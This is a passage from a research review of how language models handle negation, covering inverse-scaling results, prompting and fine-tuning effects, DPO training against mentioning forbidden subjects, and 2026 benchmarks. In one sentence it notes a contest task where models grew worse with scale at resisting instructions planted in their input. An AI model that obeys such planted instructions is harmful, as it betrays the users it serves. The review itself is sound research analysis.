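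The table also makes the U shape harder to interpret. The first fine-tuned series, whose largest model was text-davinci-001, had a U-shaped curve on the contest's questions. On the 100 selected questions, its accuracy did not recover, and text-davinci-001 did no better than the GPT-3 base model of the same size. Accuracy recovered only with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of these two models or exactly how it trained them, and it had used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. The recovery may therefore be due more to better training than to greater size.

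Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in research on the word "few". An earlier study had concluded that larger models understood "few" less well, because they more often gave "mail" a higher probability than "oil" after "Few postmen carry". Gupta calculated the same scores with "few" removed from the sentences, and they changed with model size in almost the same way. The scores had been measuring how well the models predicted what postmen usually carry. When Gupta instead compared the probability of the same final word after "few" and after "most", larger models did better, although even the best reached only about 61%.

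### How much negation does the training text need?

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small experiment that bears on the conjecture about pre-training text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of different sizes on sentences labelled positive or negative. After each sentence they added a conclusion such as "This does suggest it is good", but in a small share of cases they used "does not suggest". Then they asked the models to complete both kinds of conclusion.

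When 0.01% of the conclusions were negated, larger models did worse on the negated ones. At 0.1%, performance was U-shaped, falling and then rising with model size, and at 1% larger models did better. Training for three passes through the data instead of one had a similar effect. Performance at 0.01% became U-shaped, and at 0.1% it rose steadily with model size. On the conclusions without "not", larger models always did better.

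Zhang and colleagues suggested that this happens because training reduces the average error. Rare negated sentences contribute almost nothing to that average, so the model at first improves mainly on common sentences. Once it has learned most of those, the rare ones make up more of the remaining error and start to affect the weights.

This supports Jang and colleagues' view that the training text caused the problem, but not their pessimism about fixing it. One negated conclusion in a hundred was enough to reverse the trend, with no need to balance the data or change the architecture. However, the experiment used only one sentence pattern. Real text contains many forms of negation, often in places where the next word is easy to predict even if the negation is ignored.

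The form of negation mattered in the main experiments too. GPT-3 showed no clear inverse scaling on questions negated with a prefix, as in "unable", or by changing "can" to "cannot". Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because these forms replace a word, while the others add a separate "not".

### What changed when the prompt changed

Across the same models, accuracy could fall or rise with size depending on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on four model families. The first was the question alone (zero-shot prompting). The second added a few solved examples. The third instead added a hint to choose the wrong answer to the original question if the question contained a negation. The fourth gave examples with worked reasoning, which first answered the question without "not" and then switched to the other option.

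| Model | Question alone | Solved examples | Hint | Worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 33% | 22% | 51% | 65% |
| text-davinci-001 | 31% | 9% | 49% | 89% |
| text-davinci-003 | 71% | 80% | 86% | 98% |
| Cohere xlarge | 38% | 8% | 43% | 75% |
| Jurassic jumbo | 49% | 45% | 44% | 51% |

With the question alone, three of the four model families did worse as size increased. In the fourth, which includes the text-davinci models, accuracy fell and then rose. With worked reasoning, Zhang and colleagues classed all four families as improving with size. That description hardly fits Jurassic, whose three models scored 49%, 53% and 51%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on 100 questions.

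Solved examples without reasoning made some models much worse. Text-davinci-001 scored 9%, close to the 12% expected of a model that gets 88% of the original questions right and ignores "not" completely. It seems to have learned the format of the test from the examples, but not to reverse its answers. But Wei and colleagues found that one solved example raised the largest PaLM model's score from 40.0% to 52.7%, and one example with worked reasoning raised it to 89.0%.

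These gains show that the larger models could already answer the original question and switch to the other option when a prompt told them to. Because the worked examples spelled out the whole method, the gains don't show that the models would do this unprompted, and most users don't write prompts like that. Still, a model that scores 31% with one prompt and 89% with another has not reached a limit set by its architecture. The written steps also give the model more forward passes before it answers, so the comparison doesn't show what it could do in a single pass.

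### What a falling curve could tell a forecaster

Given the question alone, the GPT-3 models scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33%, from smallest to largest. Someone who had only these scores could reasonably have expected a somewhat larger model, trained and prompted in the same way, to do no better, and could have concluded that the errors were systematic. That was useful to know in practice because a system that overlooks "not" becomes more likely to do what it was told not to do as it gets better at the task.

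Researchers couldn't tell from the curve whether or when the trend would reverse. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to predict the scale at which a given task would recover. Results on other tasks from the contest conflicted. On one about judging bets, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. On another, which asked for a famous quotation with a changed ending, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. On a third, models first got better with scale at resisting instructions planted in the input, then got worse.

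Forecasters also couldn't tell from scores on the negated questions alone whether a model was getting worse at negation or better at everything else, and the two explanations call for opposite forecasts. To tell them apart, forecasters needed each model's score on the original questions as well, to estimate *s*, and evidence about what raises *s*. By 2023 there was evidence that changing the prompt or the share of negation in the training data could raise it, and results from the later text-davinci models suggested that further training could too.

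## Which kinds of post-training reduce negation errors?

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did better on negated questions than its earlier models. Their further training may have taught them to follow instructions in general, given them examples in which "not" changes the answer, or favoured replies that people prefer. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare models that differ in only one of them, but in many published comparisons the models differ in more than one.

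### Comparisons between commercial models

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) first tested GPT-Neo and OPT, two families of base models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. These models mostly did no better than guessing on questions about opposites and on inference problems with negation, and the larger ones did hardly any better than the smaller ones. Truong and colleagues then compared a GPT-3 model with InstructGPT, both with about 175 billion parameters.

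| Test | Guessing | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms or antonyms? | 50% | 50% | 69% | 78% |
| Negated inference (SNLI) | 33% | 27% | 64% | 67% |
| Negated inference (MNLI) | 33% | 36% | 55% | 63% |
| Negated inference (RTE) | 50% | 53% | 77% | 81% |
| Negation of part of a sentence | 33% | 47% | 65% | 68% |
| Inferences that negation reverses | 50% | 54% | 47% | 40% |

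*The hint explained the terms or said that the question required reasoning about negation.*

InstructGPT did much better on the first five tests but not on the last, which asks, for example, whether "The man does not own a dog" implies "The man does not own a mammal". Truong and colleagues suspected that the model had learned that owning a dog implies owning a mammal and wrongly applied this inference to the negated sentences. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on such examples and it got 90% of them right, so a transformer can learn to avoid this error.

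InstructGPT was also slightly worse at completing sentences like "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". Unsuitable words such as "painkiller" made up 19.5% of its top predictions, weighted by probability, compared with 17.2% for GPT-3.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from instruction tuning. The "GPT-3" in this comparison was text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned, so both models were post-trained. Truong and colleagues noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in InstructGPT's training data, which may have included very similar tasks. They concluded that instruction tuning matters much more than size, partly because Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, did well for its size. But in their published results, Flan-T5 clearly beat GPT-3 on only two of the five inference tests.

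Comparing successive generations of commercial models is even less informative. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in LLM using Soft RLLF* (2024) reports scores for GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 360 pairs of sentences with negation. The scores go up and down from one generation to the next. OpenAI used RLHF only from GPT-3.5 onwards, but the models also differ in size and pre-training data, so the changes in score are weak evidence about the effect of RLHF.

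### Open models before and after tuning

Many open models are available as both a base version and a tuned version with the same architecture and pre-training. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) compares several such pairs on 381,300 sentences generated from WordNet, a database of relations between words. About two thirds of the sentences contain a negation. Many sound odd, but when two people judged a sample of 220, each agreed with the intended answer about 90% of the time.

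The sentences come in sets like the one in the table, where a "bill" is a beak. The models had to answer "True" or "False".

| Model | Bills are commonly part of birds (true) | Bills are never part of birds (false) | Bills are commonly part of human bodies (false) | Bills are never part of human bodies (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B (base) | 86% | 12% | 11% | 90% |
| Vicuna 13B (tuned LLaMA) | 83% | 85% | 78% | 3% |
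| T5 (base) | 97% | 3% | 0.4% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5 (tuned T5) | 86% | 96% | 95% | 6% |
| Falcon 40B (base) | 91% | 14% | 12% | 83% |
| Falcon 40B (tuned) | 64% | 77% | 71% | 17% |

*Share of correct answers on sentences of each type.*

The base models answered "True" to almost everything. After tuning, they could tell true affirmative sentences from false ones, but they answered "False" to most sentences with a negation. Flan-T5 correctly answered about 98% of the negated sentences about synonyms, where the right answer was "False", but only 22% to 26% of those about antonyms, where it was "True". So the tuned models no longer ignored negation, but they treated it as a sign that the sentence was false.

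This isolates the effect of tuning much better than the comparison of commercial models, although some tuned models received slightly different prompts. However, García-Ferrero and colleagues counted an answer as "True" whenever the model gave that word a higher probability than "False". A base model that favours "True" for every sentence will score badly by this rule, even if it does so by a smaller margin when the sentence is false.

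### One model at successive stages

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a measure that avoids this problem. For each statement, the score is log P(True) − log P(False). If *A* is the probability that a random true statement has a higher score than a random false one, the model's sensitivity is

d′ = √2 · z(*A*),

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of zero, and one that ranks them the wrong way round has a negative d′. Leaning towards "True" for all statements by the same amount makes no difference.

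Laubrock applied it to 748 pairs of negated statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China", one true and one false in each pair. The models included OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers had released a version from every stage of post-training. Several base models answered poorly, even though a simple classifier could use their internal activations to separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Post-training repaired the answers. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock traced the repair by comparing the base model with a version that had only been instruction-tuned, so the repair didn't depend on preference training.

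This comparison is the clearest evidence that instruction tuning can reduce negation errors, because the models had the same size, architecture and pre-training. It doesn't show whether the improvement came from practice in following instructions or from practice with negation, since OLMo 2's instruction data contained 939,344 conversations, some of which may well have involved negation.

Two other base models, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, already judged the negated statements perfectly. Post-training therefore isn't always necessary for this simple task, although developers now add instruction data to the end of pre-training, as the Olmo 3 team did. Because Olmo 3's base model scored perfectly, the test cannot reveal any benefit from its later training stages. Its developers had also released a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which would otherwise have been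 ideal for isolating that method's effect on negation.

After post-training, the same six families of models were worse at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text, with d′ falling by 0.34 on average.

*Tulu 3* comes with versions of Llama 3.1 from before and after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so researchers could use them to repeat the comparison with harder forms of negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) leaves out post-trained models to avoid effects that depend on the tuning data.

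### Training on negation itself

When researchers add negation examples to a model's training themselves, they know what has changed, but they are uncertain how far the improvement extends beyond the kind of example they used.

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) extended the inference problems of Geiger and colleagues to sentences with an irrelevant negation and sentences with two negations. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the "not" doesn't affect whether he fell. In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", the two negations cancel out. The paper tested DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, after different kinds of training.

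| Training data | No negation | One relevant negation | Two relevant negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inference problems | 82% | 5% | 91% |
| The same, plus problems with at most one negation | 96% | 100% | 9% |
| The same, plus ScoNe's own training problems | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the standard training, DeBERTa answered as though negations were absent, which gives the right answer when there are two. Training on examples with one negation taught it to reverse the inference, but it then wrongly reversed it when there were two. It learned when to reverse only from training that included examples of both one and two negations. The words that She and colleagues swapped to create the test problems had not appeared in training, so the model hadn't simply memorised word pairs, but the test sentences were of the same kinds as the training sentences.

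They also tested text-davinci-003 without training it. With their best prompt it scored 82% overall, but only 69% on problems with one relevant negation, and below 50% when there was also an irrelevant negation. But when they asked the model to continue short stories, such as one about a student who "is not a fan of learning math", its continuations fitted the story in 92% of cases, or 95% if the prompt included examples. The model's errors on the inference problems were therefore due at least partly to the format of those problems.

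García-Ferrero and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on 268,505 of their own sentences, and its accuracy on new ones rose from 58% to 96%. When they trained it only on affirmative sentences, it got about 6% of the negated ones right. When they trained it only on negated sentences, it got 4.5% of the affirmative ones right. We would expect both low scores if a model ignores any word it doesn't need during training.

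How well the gains carried over to other forms of negation depended on which form the model was trained on. After training on affirmative sentences and negations of whole clauses, such as "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers", Vicuna got only 35% right on sentences like "Bricks are made of clay in no context". Training on the second form raised its accuracy on both to about 95%. For three of the six categories of negation tested, training on that category gave about 95% accuracy or more on all six.

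Training on sentences about a single relation between words, such as antonymy, transferred worse, and no such training set produced good results on all the others. García-Ferrero and colleagues concluded that the models were exploiting patterns in the data instead of learning negation, and suggested that handling it properly "may also require novel neural architectures". Their evidence supports the conclusion but gives little support to the suggestion about architectures, since the existing architecture reached 96% once the training covered all the patterns, and they didn't test a different one.

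Training can also target negation without using any questions like those in the test. Hosseini and colleagues penalised BERT for completing a negated Wikipedia sentence with the word that made it contradict the original sentence. The model then made fewer errors on negated facts and did better on inference problems with negation. After fine-tuning on a small set of inference problems, it got 74% of the negated ones right, compared with 65% for the original BERT. After fine-tuning on either of two much larger sets, it was ahead by less than two points. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning on so many inference problems had made the model forget what it had learned about negation.

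The method didn't work as well on BERT-large. At the learning rate used for the smaller BERT, its error on one group of negated facts rose from 23.0% to 23.5%. A higher learning rate reduced the error to 20.9%, but the model then completed fewer of the original facts correctly. Hosseini and colleagues thought the settings needed more tuning, so this doesn't show that the method is less effective on larger models.

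### "Unhappy" and "not happy"

English can express negation with affixes, as in "unable" and "careless", with single words such as "not", or with phrases such as "no longer". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy could differ greatly depending on whether a question used a prefix or "not" to express the same negation. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) compared affixes, single words and phrases to see which form is most useful to train on.

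Researchers trained a model to predict, from one Wikipedia sentence alone, whether the next sentence contained a negation. The first sentence often gives a clue. For instance, "The room was extremely hot and crowded" might well be followed by "Everyone felt uncomfortable inside". They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on questions about passages with negation and tested it on CondaQA, a set of similar questions.

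Training on words with negative affixes, such as "unable", raised the model's accuracy from 54% to 68%, while training on single negative words or phrases raised it to about 65%. The gain from affix training was about as large on questions about single words as on those about affixes, so learning from words like "unable" also helped with words like "not". The improvement was much smaller for Llama 3.2, a more recent model. Its 3-billion-parameter version went from 58.9% to 59.6%, which could be due to chance.

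The evidence that affixes are better is weak. When Tan and Blanco trained on six expressions of each type, with equal numbers of examples, RoBERTa scored 66.4% with affixes, 66.1% with single words and 65.8% with phrases. The original advantage of affixes may have come mostly from variety, since there were 167 different affixed words and only 36 single words. An earlier version of the same training, in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), used only "not", "n't" and "never" and reached 67.3%.

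Much of the gain may not have come from negation. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained the models on affirmative sentences from the same source, using the standard task of predicting whether one sentence follows another. They report that this made performance worse. On CondaQA, it did for BERT and both Llama models, but RoBERTa rose from 54.1% to 63.9%, a gain about 70% as large as the one it got from training with affixes.

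### Preference training and the pink elephant

People who are told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, studied a similar problem in chatbots, which often mention a subject after being told not to. They wanted a model to obey "do not mention X" for any X a user or developer might choose later, so training it to avoid a fixed list of subjects would not have been enough. They proceeded in five steps.

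1. They used GPT-4 to produce about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas. One was the forbidden "pink elephant" and the other the permitted "grey elephant".
2. A second model, StableBeluga2, planned and wrote conversations in which a chatbot discussed the permitted subject but mentioned the forbidden one in its last reply.
3. StableBeluga2 criticised that reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject.
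4. The researchers removed conversations where the original reply didn't mention the subject or the rewritten one still did. This left 162,000 conversations on 29 topics.
5. They used DPO to train two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to prefer the rewritten reply to the original. They set β to 0.5, a fairly high value, to keep the models' other behaviour close to what it had been.

The starting models, called OpenHermes, were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2. For the test, the researchers used pairs of subjects that had not appeared in training and chose conversations likely to lead to the forbidden subject. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned that subject. In a sample of 200 replies, its judgments matched one human judge's on 94.5% and another's on 98.5%.

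| Model | Mentions it without an instruction | Mentions it when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| The same after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| The same after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Instruction tuning alone had not taught OpenHermes to obey this instruction at all. After DPO, the larger model mentioned the forbidden subject less than half as often as before when told not to, and just as often as before without that instruction. It had therefore learned to respond to the instruction, not just to avoid certain subjects. Its scores on general tests changed little.

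Castricato and colleagues tested the same models before and after the extra training, so the improvement must have come from that training. It may not have come from using preferences in particular, since they didn't train a comparison model to imitate the rewritten replies. They considered the conversations unsuitable for imitation because the chatbot had to steer away from what the user was asking about.

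They also left harder cases to future work, such as forbidding a whole category or more than one thing at once. Even with the simple instruction, the best trained model still failed 15% of the time. Two years later, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) described the same problem as widespread in instruction-tuned models and found that naming a forbidden word sometimes made it more likely to appear.

### Imitation and preference on the same questions

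Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared training methods directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where the model should name a city other than Madrid. They trained it further on negated factual questions, using imitation, DPO or the penalty from Hosseini and colleagues, then tested it on five other sets of questions.

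| Further training | Answer changes when the question is negated | Changed answer is of the right type | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Penalty | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| DPO | 99% | 53% | 84% |

*The first column covers questions whose original version the model answered correctly. Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer, averaged over types of answer.*

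DPO almost eliminated repeated answers, but nearly half of the new answers were of the wrong type. Multiplying the first two columns gives the approximate share of questions with a new answer of the right type. It was 45% before training, 52% after DPO or the penalty, and 86% after imitation. On this measure preference training barely helped, although preference pairs with more suitable preferred replies might have worked better.

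Imitation also had a weakness, because the model learned to repeat the same few answers. When the negation ruled out the answer it gave most often, the model changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before training. Yoon and colleagues largely avoided both problems with a method that corrects the model more strongly when it is more confident in its original answer.

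## How well do the models of 2026 handle negation?

Language models of 2026 often answer a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" as if the "not" were missing. Yoon and colleagues published results for eight models in October 2026. When a model had correctly answered a question without the "not", it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. Recent models do much better at some other tasks involving negation, such as describing something without using a forbidden word.

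### Bare negated questions

Yoon and colleagues took questions from six existing data sets. Two were about real-world facts, two required reasoning about people with invented names, and two were about images. A program negated the questions with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", which gave 105,048 question pairs after filtering, about half of them for testing. Each model answered the original and the negated question separately, so it could not see its earlier answer. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then judged whether the original answer was right and whether the two answers meant the same thing.

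| Model | Original questions right | Answer changes under negation | Changed answer is of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
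| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

*The second column of figures covers only questions whose original version the model answered correctly. Llama and OLMo did not take the image questions.*

The two commercial models, Luna and Sonnet 5, did no better than the best open one. Among the three Gemma models, larger ones changed their answers more often, the opposite of the inverse scaling researchers found in 2022. But on one of the two data sets about invented people, the smallest model changed its answers 66% of the time, the middle one 50% and the largest 70%.

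The change rate is close to a direct measurement of *s*, the probability that a model registers the negation. The estimate of *s* for text-davinci-003, the best of the older models on NeQA, was 0.73, higher than any rate in this table. This doesn't mean models have got worse, because the tasks differ. NeQA offered two options, so a model that rejected one had only the other to choose, whereas here it had to come up with an alternative itself.

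Qwen3.5 matters for arguments from architecture because, unlike the other models, it uses standard attention in only some of its layers. The rest use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a running summary. Its score was in the middle of the range, which gives no sign that this change of design solves the problem. This is weak evidence, because Qwen3.5 is a single model with its own training data and still has some standard attention. The large differences among the Gemma models also show that models with broadly the same design can have very different error rates.

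### How far the test can be trusted

People hardly ever ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, and the question "What is never the capital of India?" is odder still. A reader could reasonably take it for a misprint and answer the question the writer probably meant. The filtering did not address this, because Yoon and colleagues told Luna to accept unusual questions as long as they were grammatical, clear and negated the whole of the original statement. Luna rejected 17% of the questions, mostly on the last criterion, and 84% of the questions that failed it contained "never". When three of the researchers rated 240 questions, they all agreed on that criterion for only 77%.

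The published rates combine the four wordings, so they don't show how much of the repetition comes from the strangest ones. In one analysis, Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer under some wordings and changed it under others for 150 of 400 factual questions. Yoon and colleagues also did not ask people the questions, and people might sometimes have answered "Madrid" too.

The questions are odd, so the result is much weaker evidence of how often users will meet this error. Their oddness matters less for the conclusion that the models handle negation inconsistently, because a model that took all the questions for misprints would repeat its answer nearly every time, and none of the eight did.

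Luna's double role as judge and test subject is a smaller problem. Deciding whether "Madrid" and "Paris" are the same answer is easy, and Luna agreed with the majority of three human judges on 98% of such decisions. That figure comes only from answers by Gemma 3 12B, so Luna may be less reliable on answers written in another style. But any bias in its own favour was too small to put it ahead of Sonnet 5 or the two best open models.

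The scoring probably makes the models look better than they are, because a new answer counts as a change even if it is another correct answer to the original question. If someone has two occupations, for example, a model could name one when asked what the person's occupation is and the other when asked what it is not. Yoon and colleagues removed questions with several right answers from one data set for this reason, but they list no such rule for the factual data sets.

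The most serious gap is that Yoon and colleagues do not state, for any model, whether it reasoned before answering. Many current models can write a chain of thought first, and developers can often switch this on or off. The setting is missing both from the account of the evaluation and from the extended results, which break the figures down by model, data set and confidence. If Luna and Sonnet 5 answered immediately, their rates may be a poor guide to what the same models do when they reason first. Worked reasoning removed nearly all of text-davinci-003's errors on NeQA, so it could plausibly remove most of the repetition here. If the two models did reason first, the result is much more worrying, because the repetition persisted despite the reasoning.

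Quick answers are the more useful evidence for an argument from architecture, because they come closer to testing a single forward pass. But the missing setting leaves open the main question about deployed models. The test also does not cover the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

### Yes-or-no questions

Another way to test negation is to ask whether a conclusion is true and then whether it is false. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, from July 2026, tested 29 models this way, using 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". A typical prompt begins with "Savir must be at the party", followed by the question "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The negated version uses "Is it false that…?", which reverses the correct answer. The researchers turned off chain of thought where they could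 and counted only the first token of each answer.

Accuracy over all the models fell from 71% to 58% when "Is it false that…?" replaced "Is it true that…?" It fell from 70% to 56% when "incorrect" replaced "correct", and from 68% to 49% when "invalid" replaced "valid". Negation therefore lowered accuracy by 13 to 19 points even in these fairly clear questions.

The drop was much larger when the question used a separate "not". Models answered 52.3% of questions correctly when the wording was "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 33.6% when it was "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

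The scoring behind this apparently dramatic failure is based on a reading of the questions that many English speakers would not share. Someone who asks "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" is usually inviting the listener to agree, so "yes" means that it is correct. Under this rhetorical reading, the right answers are reversed, and a model that answers every question yes or no would score 100% minus its published score. The researchers acknowledge the ambiguity.

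| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid", as scored | The same answers under the rhetorical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.5% | 44.6% | 55.4% |

Under that reading, the two Claude models do about as well with "not" as with the negative prefix, so their answers seem to follow the usual meaning of the question. Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b do worse with "not" than with the prefix under either reading, which suggests that their answers switched between the two readings.

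The rhetorical reading doesn't explain everything. "Is it not probable that…?" also invites agreement, yet accuracy on it was 56.5%, compared with 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?" Many of the models' errors also had nothing to do with negation. The researchers scored each model by the lower of two figures, its accuracy on questions where the answer was "yes" and its accuracy on those where the answer was "no". Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and only ten did when the negated questions were excluded, because many models favoured one answer whatever the question.

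A similar problem affects some widely cited figures on moral judgments. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with the second statement as endorsing the robbery. By this measure, four small open models endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time with the plain wording and 77% of the time with the negated wording.

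The small models therefore disagreed with both statements about three quarters of the time. A model that ignored "not" would do that, but so would a model that tends to disagree with any statement about what someone should do. The rate rose to 100% for statements like "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", but these statements differ in much more than the negation.

Elkins and Chun also had people read 198 of the responses from all the models. Of the 102 that the measure counted as endorsements, the readers found that 39 did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the model's written reasoning opposed it. By the human coding, the endorsement rate was 34% with the plain wording and 26% with simple negation. The models' one-word verdicts were much less stable than the views they then expressed.

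The commercial models gave steadier verdicts on average. Endorsement rose from 25% to 34% for the American models and fell from 37% to 21% for the Chinese ones. Some individual dilemmas still produced large swings, such as the robbery dilemma, where the American models went from 40% to 98%. Grok 4.1's endorsement rates under the four wordings differed by at most 20 points with reasoning and 47 without.

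The 77% is how often open models endorsed actions in dilemmas where nobody had prohibited anything, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites it as the rate at which they endorse "prohibited actions". Elkins and Chun say that they measured opinions about what someone else should do, and that nobody has yet tested whether the instability extends to following instructions.

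### Negation in a passage

Negation in ordinary reading usually comes with context, which removes much of the oddness. CondaQA, a test from 2022, has questions about passages that contain a negation, and about edited versions that rephrase the negation, change what it applies to, or remove it. A model that answers from general knowledge may get the original right but is unlikely to get every version right.

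Tan and Blanco bring together results for models released over six years.

| Model | Year | Trained on CondaQA? | Accuracy | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2018 | Yes | 46.8% | 2.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | Yes | 54.1% | 12.7% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-large | 2022 | Yes | 66.7% | 30.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | No | 54.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | No | 48.6% | 2.1% |
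| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | No | 58.9% | 14.8% |

The table shows no steady improvement over time, but its newest models are very small for their period. Their results are for 3-billion-parameter models without special training, so they don't measure how well the large models of 2026 understand a passage containing a negation.

The edited passages show how the small models go wrong. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly both before and after a rephrasing in 62.5% of cases, but in only 30.1% when the edit changed what the negation applied to. It often found an answer that fitted the passage's topic but frequently missed a change in the negation that should have changed that answer.

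The same model has mixed results on older tests. It scored 63% on NeQA, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, almost 60 times as large, scored 33%. The prompts may have differed, but a gap that wide suggests that better training can make up for a large difference in size. The model scored 48.5%, about the same as guessing, on the inference problems of Geiger and colleagues, where "not" reverses the conclusion.

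That score does not prove a limit on transformers. After training on matching examples, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large exceeded 99% on several sets of such inference problems, though they are roughly a tenth of the size of Llama 3.2 3B.

### Obeying a prohibition

Instructions such as "do not mention the price" are probably the most common way a user's negation affects a model's output. A model can obey them only by writing something else, and how hard that is depends on how many acceptable alternatives there are.

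*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models with 194 Italian cards for Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. The test also banned words with the same root as a forbidden word. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, 34% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions happened to be acceptable, compared with 91.2% when the prompt listed them. Even a small model can therefore obey a prohibition most of the time, at least in a short prompt that leaves it free to choose its words.

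The other model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was tested with reasoning on and off. It succeeded on 97.4% of the cards with reasoning (about 5 failures) and 72.2% without (about 54 failures). With reasoning, it never used a forbidden word itself, only related forms of one. OpenAI had trained this model to reason before answering, so turning reasoning off may have put it at an unusual disadvantage. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B did better than gpt-oss-20b did without reasoning. The comparison still shows how much the results of a negation test can depend on whether reasoning is on, which Yoon and colleagues did not state.

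Prohibitions are harder to obey when they rule out the only obvious answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to complete 2,500 prompts with a single word while forbidding the expected one. For instance, it might have to complete "Water freezes at zero degrees ___" without "Celsius". If *P*₀ is the probability that the model would give the forbidden word without the prohibition, the chance that it breaks the rule is approximately

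σ(−2.95 + 2.76 *P*₀),

where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when *P*₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. Some increase is unavoidable, since a word that the model was never going to use is easy to avoid. Where *P*₀ was at least 0.8, the instruction still cut the forbidden word's frequency by almost half or more. So the model did respond to the prohibition, but often not strongly enough. Yoon and colleagues found the same tendency with negated questions, where models generally repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

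A habit can have a similar effect to a likely word. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed more than 99% of coding rules that matched how they normally write programs, but the rate was about nine percentage points lower for rules that conflicted with those habits. Rules of the form "use X" appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y", so a developer who wants to avoid Y may do better to name the alternative.

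Two other studies looked for the pink-elephant effect, also called the white bear effect, in language models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden concept rebounded immediately after the instruction, and more strongly when longer or related text followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found no consistent rebound of the strongest kind. A forbidden concept was still detectable inside the models, but less so than one the prompt had simply mentioned. This trace doesn't mean the model will break the rule, since it has to represent a forbidden word in some form to avoid it.

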